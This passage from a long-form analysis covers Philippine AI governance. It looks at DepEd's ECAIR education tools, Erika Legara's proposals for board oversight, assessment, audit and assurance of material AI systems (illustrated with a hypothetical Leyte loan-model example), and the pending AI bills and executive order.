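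The team treated the model as a decision aid for officials, not an automated system for assigning students. They wanted staff to inspect schools and override the results where necessary, since a private school with empty seats may still lack teachers. To comply with the Data Privacy Act, they removed identities from the records and combined the records into totals for pairs of schools before the analysis.

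### Exams, donations and records

DUNONG automates the processing of the National Qualifying Examination for School Heads, which aspiring principals must pass. It also shows DepEd's training academy which skills candidates lack. DepEd says the software speeds up the release of results and reduces outsourcing. At the end of 2025, the department reported that 4,410 people had passed that year and estimated its savings at ₱5 million. The savings are plausible because DepEd pays contractors for less of the work, but the number who passed depends on the candidates and the pass mark, so it does not show how well the software works. That number is also small compared with the more than 24,000 vacancies DepEd was trying to fill.

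TALINO serves the Adopt-A-School Program, through which companies and other donors support public schools. It maps what schools lack and gives priority to remote and underserved ones. ECAIR handed the first phase to the programme's secretariat in 2025. DepEd says the map makes allocation faster and more transparent, but the 2025 progress reports did not include donation counts from before and after the map was introduced. A simple test would be to check whether the neediest schools now receive a larger share of donations. Donors may still choose schools near their offices over those given priority.

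DepEd claimed a larger gain for SALIKSEEK, saying it cut the time needed to get education data from weeks to seconds. That speed is useful to planners only if the answers are right, and generative AI can produce a wrong figure as fluently as a correct one. LIGTAS deals with hazards at schools, an earlier interest of Legara's. It links the risk of floods, landslides and extreme heat to data such as reading proficiency, so that officials can plan for lost school days as well as damaged buildings.

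The quality of all these systems, including the dropout warnings and maps of school needs, depends on records that different offices keep in different forms. In December 2025 Angara said that data quality had improved markedly in a year but still had "a long way to go". In April 2026 Legara named linking disconnected systems as the main challenge, and Daily Tribune's *DepEd unveils AI suite to modernize school management* (2026) identified her as ECAIR's managing director.

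### Safeguards and classroom AI

At the June 2025 forum, University of the Philippines president Angelo Jimenez raised privacy, ethical standards and the question of whom AI in education should serve. Aniceto Orbeta, then president of PIDS, warned that without inclusive policies, AI could widen inequality. Children's privacy is a greater concern in screening than in the subsidy study, which used totals for pairs of schools. To help teachers find which children need help, SIGLA and SABAY have to produce results about individual children, from images or speech that may identify them.

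DepEd's stated safeguards are general. Angara promised to use AI "always with safeguards, transparency, and strong human oversight", according to The Post's *DepEd underscores responsible use of AI in basic education* (2026). Before expanding a tool, ECAIR requires technical readiness, a part of the department to take ownership of it, built-in governance and open implementation, according to Manila Bulletin's *DepEd showcases Filipino-led AI innovation at global education summit* (2026). ECAIR also has a three-level review for its own projects. For a parent, the practical questions are how long a school keeps a child's recording, who can see the result and how to challenge it.

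The Philippines is one of six countries in a British-supported programme run by EdTech Hub, a research partnership that will document evidence and outcomes from ECAIR's work, according to DepEd. Legara said that the arrangement "ensures we are not building in isolation". This outside scrutiny may help, and its most valuable result would be published error rates.

GMA News' *DepEd uses AI to fix data, leadership gaps* reported that in December 2025 Angara was still presenting AI as a way to improve data, appointments and the allocation of resources, not as new classroom technology that might add to teachers' work. *Are our schools ready for AI?* (Tupaz and Huesca, 2026) described students already using chatbots to structure essays and teachers using AI to generate quizzes. By June 2026 DepEd had approved AI in the classroom, and *DepEd OKs classroom AI, now we must build the safety control*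 (Sueno, 2026) called for controls to go with it.

DepEd planned to add AI concepts to the curriculum and to introduce training modules for teachers by the second quarter of 2026, with help from partners including the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to Daily Tribune (2026). That timetable left, at best, only months between teacher training and classroom approval. The plan also faced the shortage of AI trainers that Legara had described in 2023, in a school system far larger than any master's programme.

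## Governing AI before there is an AI law

At the June 2025 forum where ECAIR presented its school projects, Legara said that governance "begins where principles leave off". Unless an organisation sets clear policies, assigns responsibility and enforces its principles, she said, its ethics are "just theory". PIDS reported that she wanted governance to cover an AI system from design and testing through to retirement. Without governance, she expected discrimination, misinformation and exclusion, and possibly a collapse of trust. Angelo, in *'AI SANS RULES IS HARMFUL'*, also quoted her as saying that most of the difficulty with AI is "a people problem".

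Legara had a survey figure to support this. According to Calma, in *Back to basics (conclusion)*, she told company directors in a 2025 webinar that she had asked more than 150 compliance officers who should be accountable if AI fails, and that 40% had chosen the algorithm. An organisation that blames an algorithm holds nobody responsible, because an algorithm cannot be dismissed or made to compensate a customer. The figure is rough, since some respondents may have meant only that the algorithm would cause the failure. It still matters because companies rely on compliance officers to know who is accountable for what.

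### ECAIR's three levels of review

ECAIR divides the responsibility among three groups. Developers and data scientists check compliance daily, risk and documentation teams then review the work, and an AI Governance Council provides strategic oversight, particularly of high-risk projects. For a tool that screens children's speech, the developers might check each day that recordings are stored as the rules require. The risk team might ask for error rates by home language, and the council might decide whether the tool is ready for more schools.

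Under this arrangement, someone other than the developers checks their work, and the council's time is saved for projects that could do serious harm. Legara wanted riskier projects to face stricter controls, but without ever "stalling the value we are supposed to create". Taken literally, that condition would undermine the controls, because a council that may never stall a project cannot stop a bad one. She also called the three levels an internal accountability system. Such a system can more easily catch a developer's carelessness than withstand pressure from a department that wants its tools in schools by a certain date.

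### Which AI a board should worry about

Legara turned from her own centre to private companies in two articles for BusinessWorld. In *A board's expectations on AI strategy and governance*, published in February, Legara (2026) wrote that ordinary office software now includes AI and that no board can examine every feature. She therefore separated low-risk features from "material" AI systems, which influence consequential decisions.

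Low-risk features include spelling help, meeting transcription, email sorting and chatbots that pass customers to the right desk without deciding anything. A company can usually manage these under its existing rules for IT, purchasing and data. Material systems include those for credit approval, pricing, fraud detection, hiring and insurance claims. Her Philippine examples were remittance verification, identity checks on bank customers and automated lending.

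The line depends on what a decision does to people, and little on how sophisticated the software is. That is sensible, but it means that a tool can cross the line when only its use changes. A program that summarises documents is low-risk until a recruiter starts reading its summaries instead of the job applications. Legara listed the assumption that embedded tools fall outside formal governance among the usual causes of failure. Carmelo Alcala, a compliance and risk manager who spoke at the same webinar, warned directors of a related risk, that their vendors might be using ChatGPT to summarise confidential board papers.

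For material systems, she wanted directors to be able to say who is accountable when an AI-enabled decision has unintended consequences, and how the problem reaches the board. She also wanted them to decide how much automation to accept in critical processes and which decisions must stay with people. She did not insist on a special AI council, since a smaller company can use its audit or risk committee.

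She based this oversight on how companies govern expected credit loss models, which estimate how much borrowers will fail to repay. Such a model has a clear owner, documented assumptions, independent validation and stress tests, and committees regularly challenge its results. Legara, who had recently left a bank's board, argued that complex models need more scrutiny and that their complexity doesn't excuse a lack of it.

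### Duties that do not depend on a law

In March, Legara argued against waiting for Congress to pass an AI law. She wrote that legislation is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for responsible AI governance because firms are "already moral agents" with ethical obligations to their stakeholders. She said the argument came from research she was developing with colleagues on generative AI in economies where regulation lags behind the technology.

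Philosophers disagree about whether a company, as distinct from the people in it, can be a moral agent, but Legara's conclusion holds either way. If a loan officer would be wrong to refuse a customer for a bad reason, the directors cannot make the refusal acceptable by buying software that refuses the customer for the same reason.

Some of the duties are also legal. NDV Law's *The AI Governance Frontier* explains that under the Data Privacy Act of 2012, a company that controls personal data remains responsible for it even when an AI vendor processes it. But the Act covers only part of the problem, because a company can fully protect a customer's data and still use it to make an unfair decision.

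### Assessment, audit and assurance

After setting expectations, a board also needs to check whether its managers have met them. Legara's March article describes three ways to do this, which she thought people too often confused.

In a risk assessment, an organisation's own staff ask what could go wrong with a system, how likely that is and how much harm it would do, and they repeat the exercise as the model and its surroundings change. In an audit, someone sufficiently independent of the people responsible for the system gathers evidence and compares it with a defined standard or policy. Assurance is the formal opinion that results from an audit, written for outsiders such as regulators, investors and the public.

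Two international standards matter most here. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to run its AI. ISAE 3000 sets out how accountants and other practitioners give assurance on matters other than historical financial information. It allows either reasonable assurance, which is comparable to a financial audit, or limited assurance, which is closer to a review and involves less work. Many listed Philippine companies already commission assurance on their sustainability reports, often under ISAE 3000, so Legara expected directors to find the procedure familiar.

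### A loan application from Leyte

Typhoon Haiyan devastated the province of Leyte in 2013. Legara told the directors that a model that penalises people from Leyte because of typhoon history in effect punishes them twice. Her example does not depend on the kind of model, but credit approval is on her list of material systems, and a loan model shows how each of her checks would work.

Suppose a bank refuses to lend to anyone whose estimated chance of default is above 10%, and 8% of its borrowers outside Leyte default. The table gives illustrative figures for its past borrowers in Leyte.

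| Period | Borrowers in Leyte | Defaults | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years after the typhoon | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| Eight other years | 800 | 64 | 8% |
| All ten years | 1,000 | 124 | 12.4% |

A model that is given the province but not the year learns the figure in the last row. It turns down a typical applicant from Leyte, although people there repay as reliably as anyone else in a normal year.

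Because the model determines who gets credit, it counts as material. The bank should name an owner, perhaps the head of consumer lending, and a route for complaints to reach the board's risk committee. The owner's staff then carry out the risk assessment. They would find the applicant's province among the inputs, or a proxy for it, such as the branch that took the application, so deleting the province is not enough.

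They would also face the harder problem that the model may be making no statistical error. If a typhoon of that size strikes about once in ten years, 12.4% is a good forecast of long-run defaults. The remaining objection is moral, that someone who has already lost a house to a storm should not also lose the loan that would pay for the repairs.

The bank still has to cover its losses, but it can do that without refusing the applicant. If 5% of its borrowers live in Leyte, the extra 4.4 percentage points of defaults there raise its overall default rate by only about 0.2 points. The bank could hold a reserve for typhoons, insure against them or charge every borrower slightly more. Borrowers in Manila would then help pay for storm losses in Leyte. The directors should make that choice, and a data scientist should not make it for them by keeping or removing a variable.

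An auditor could examine either the bank's management system or the model. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would show that the bank has a process for finding problems like this one, but not that the process had found it. To test the model, the auditor could resubmit old applications with the address and everything correlated with it changed, then count how many decisions switched. The bank might also have to lend to a small random sample of the people it refused, because nobody can tell from its records whether they would have repaid.

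Finally, suppose the bank announces that its model treats every province fairly and hires a practitioner to give assurance on the claim. The model passes if "fair" means that predicted default rates match actual ones over ten years, but fails if it means that applicants with the same income and repayment record get the same answer wherever they live. Because the opinion depends on the criteria, readers should check them before relying on it. The bank would also have to repeat the tests after the next typhoon, because retraining on new defaults could bring the penalty back.

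The Philippine central bank issued AI governance principles in 2026 for the financial institutions it supervises, according to Quisumbing Torres' *Philippines BSP releases AI governance framework* (2026). The principles cover bias, transparency and accountability, but they are voluntary.

### The bills in Congress

Congress had not passed an AI law by early December 2026. Rappler's *How AI governance is taking shape in the Philippines* (2026) reported about 40 AI bills in the House and seven in the Senate, including one from Pia Cayetano for a national framework on safe and ethical AI.

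The main House proposal is the Artificial Intelligence Development and Regulation Act, a substitute bill that merges 26 bills, three resolutions and a privilege speech. It would create a Philippine AI Commission under the Department of Information and Communications Technology (DICT), which could use its powers only after meeting set readiness requirements. Bayoran reported in *Benitez pushes balanced AI regulation* that Javier Miguel Benitez, who leads the working group drafting the bill, presented it to business executives on 30 June. The group held its second meeting on 13 July, according to UP CIDS's *DSPPP submits policy brief on AI governance to House of Representatives*.

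*Shaping the Blueprint* (Florano, Marfil and colleagues, 2026) goes through the draft bill section by section. The bill sorts AI into four tiers. It bans the first outright, and Benitez gave AI-generated abuse imagery and vote manipulation as examples of prohibited uses. High-risk systems need registration and a conformity assessment, which checks them against the law's requirements. Limited-risk systems need only a light notification, and minimal-risk systems are exempt.

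The draft presumes that AI in financial services is high-risk, so the bank in the Leyte example would probably have to register its model. The applicant would have the right to know that a machine made the decision, to get an explanation a layperson can follow, to contest the result and to have a human review it. Legara's proposals give applicants no equivalent rights that they could enforce. The draft's penalties range from ₱100,000 to ₱10 million in fines and from six months to twelve years in prison. The draft also lists education as high-risk, so it could cover ECAIR's own screening tools.

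The bill offers a safe harbour, or protection from penalties, to companies that can document that they follow recognised standards. This would give a board a strong reason to adopt the voluntary discipline Legara recommends. But if the commission recognised ISO/IEC 42001 as sufficient, a bank could be protected by a certificate for its management system while its loan model kept rejecting people from Leyte.

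At a forum in May, Florano and colleagues polled participants on the proposals. Four-fifths of those who answered wanted a law that set general principles and left the details to agencies, and 24 of 26 supported prison as a possible penalty. No question received more than 49 answers, and the participants had chosen to attend, so the poll is a poor guide to public opinion. It is more useful for finding disputes, such as whether the regulator should belong to DICT or the science department, and whether cities may pass their own AI rules, which the bill does not address.

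President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. signed Executive Order 131 on 12 November 2026, while Congress was still deliberating on an AI law. The order adopts a national AI governance framework and creates a National Artificial Intelligence Council that reports to him, according to Newsbytes.PH's *Marcos Jr. issues EO creating AI council to oversee PH policy* (2026). The framework covers ethics, standards and assurance, a risk-based policy toolkit, and resources. A think tank in the House had recommended such an order in February 2025 as a stopgap until a law passed. The council may reduce overlap between departments, but an executive order cannot create new crimes, so prison terms like those in the House bill still require an act of Congress.

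### Whether the bills copy Europe

Ferrer (2026), in *AI legislation taking a wrong turn in the Philippines*, accused Congress of "copying the wrong homework". He argued that the European Union wrote its AI Act for places that develop advanced AI as well as use it. He said the Philippines mostly uses systems built elsewhere, and the harm comes from their use, in the form of lost outsourcing jobs and deepfakes.

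Benitez replied to this kind of criticism in his June speech, saying that the drafters had compared foreign frameworks without copying any. The four tiers still look European, but the criticism applies less well to other parts of the draft. Philstar.com's *Proposed AI bill gains momentum in Congress* (2026) found that the draft has more provisions for building AI than for restricting it, including computing access for Filipino researchers. The draft also divides responsibility among everyone in the supply chain by role, and the European law itself places duties on organisations that use high-risk AI.

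Ferrer's point is strongest when a foreign supplier refuses to explain its product. A Philippine bank that buys a credit model from abroad may not know what data it was trained on, and a country with a small market has little power to make the supplier disclose this. Legara's approach suits such a country in one respect, because it starts with the company that uses the system. The bank can test how the model treats applicants from Leyte without seeing the supplier's code, and it can refuse to buy a model that fails.

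Others disagree about whether the Philippines should regulate AI through one large law. The Commission on Human Rights' *Position Paper on House Bills Promoting the Development and Regulation* calls for a single "mother bill" with compulsory human rights impact assessments and an independent oversight body. Bayongan, Huesca and Tupaz (2026), in *Where does the Philippines stand on AI regulation?*, warn against a monolithic law assembled from foreign ones. They note that Vietnam has a comprehensive, risk-based law while Japan chose a lighter one, and argue that the Philippines first needs coordination, studies and enough trained staff to enforce whatever it adopts.

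### Deepfakes and disinformation

Legara does not appear to have taken a public position on any particular bill or on how to regulate deepfakes, and has mentioned misinformation only as one of the harms of ungoverned AI.

AI-generated fakes are already part of Philippine politics. Ferrer reports that Senator Ronald dela Rosa and Mayor Sebastian Duterte shared an AI-generated video of fake student interviews about the impeachment of Vice President Sara Duterte. Dela Rosa defended it because he agreed with the message. Angelo's report of the 2025 forum gives a 1,530% increase in deepfakes, the steepest in the Asia-Pacific region, though the percentage may be that large only because the starting number was small.

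The House has passed a bill against troll farms, networks of fake accounts, and AI-generated images, video and audio released without disclosure and intended to mislead the public, according to Newsbytes.PH's *House passes bill targeting troll farms, fake accounts* (2026). Media advocates fear the bill threatens free speech and would prefer a general framework for responsible AI, according to Eco-Business' *Philippine anti-online disinformation bill feared to threaten freedom of speech*. Their worry is reasonable because officials would have to judge whether someone meant to mislead, and satire also uses invented scenes.

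Corporate governance of the kind Legara teaches can stop a bank or a broadcaster from publishing a fake by mistake, but it does little against troll farms, which have no audit committees and exist to deceive people.

### What companies will do without penalties

Voluntary governance works best when fairness is also profitable. If the typhoon defaults were a one-off, the bank in the Leyte example is turning away good customers, and a careful risk assessment would earn it money. But if such storms are likely to return, treating customers fairly costs the bank money, and a board under pressure to make profits may decide that an accurate model is good enough. Derick Ohmar Adil, who works on AI governance at Globe Telecom, said companies treat it as an afterthought because "we can't attach revenue to governance", as Cruz reported in BusinessWorld.

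Legara's own test, that principles are only theory until someone enforces them, also applies to a board's promises about AI. Directors can discipline a manager who ignores the rules, but under a voluntary system nobody disciplines the directors. She is right that companies can act before there is a law and that a law would not be sufficient, but this does not mean that enough companies will act without one.

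Her comparisons with finance also suggest that compulsion matters. She credited the rise of the financial audit to decades of standard-setting, professional development and lessons from corporate failures. The law also played a part, because it requires large companies to have their accounts audited whether or not their directors see the value. Banks maintain their credit loss models because accounting rules and supervisors require them to.

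At the 2025 forum, Eugene Rex Jalao of the University of the Philippines warned that too much regulation would stifle innovation, and preferred ethical frameworks and continuous evaluation of models. His concern is a reason to reserve penalties for serious cases, but a weaker reason to have none in lending and hiring, where the people affected rarely learn enough to complain.

Legara also acknowledged that the auditing profession is not ready for her proposal. Not all auditors have the necessary skills in machine learning, bias and data governance, and the methods for applying ISAE 3000 to AI are still developing. ISO/IEC 42006, which sets out the competence required of bodies that certify AI management systems, dates only from July 2025. Auditors who give opinions before they are ready could do harm by making poor systems look safe.

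She advised companies that are not ready for formal assurance to start with regular assessments of their material systems, even informal ones. This is good advice for a board that wants to learn, but outsiders can't check anything unless the company publishes some results. A bank could start by reporting its approval rates by province for applicants with similar incomes and repayment records, which would cost far less than a formal opinion.

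The shortage of auditors would persist even if Congress passed the House bill. Every high-risk system would need a conformity assessment, and many of the qualified assessors would come from the same small pool. The bill requires the regulator to prove it is ready before using its powers, but companies and their assessors would also need time to prepare.
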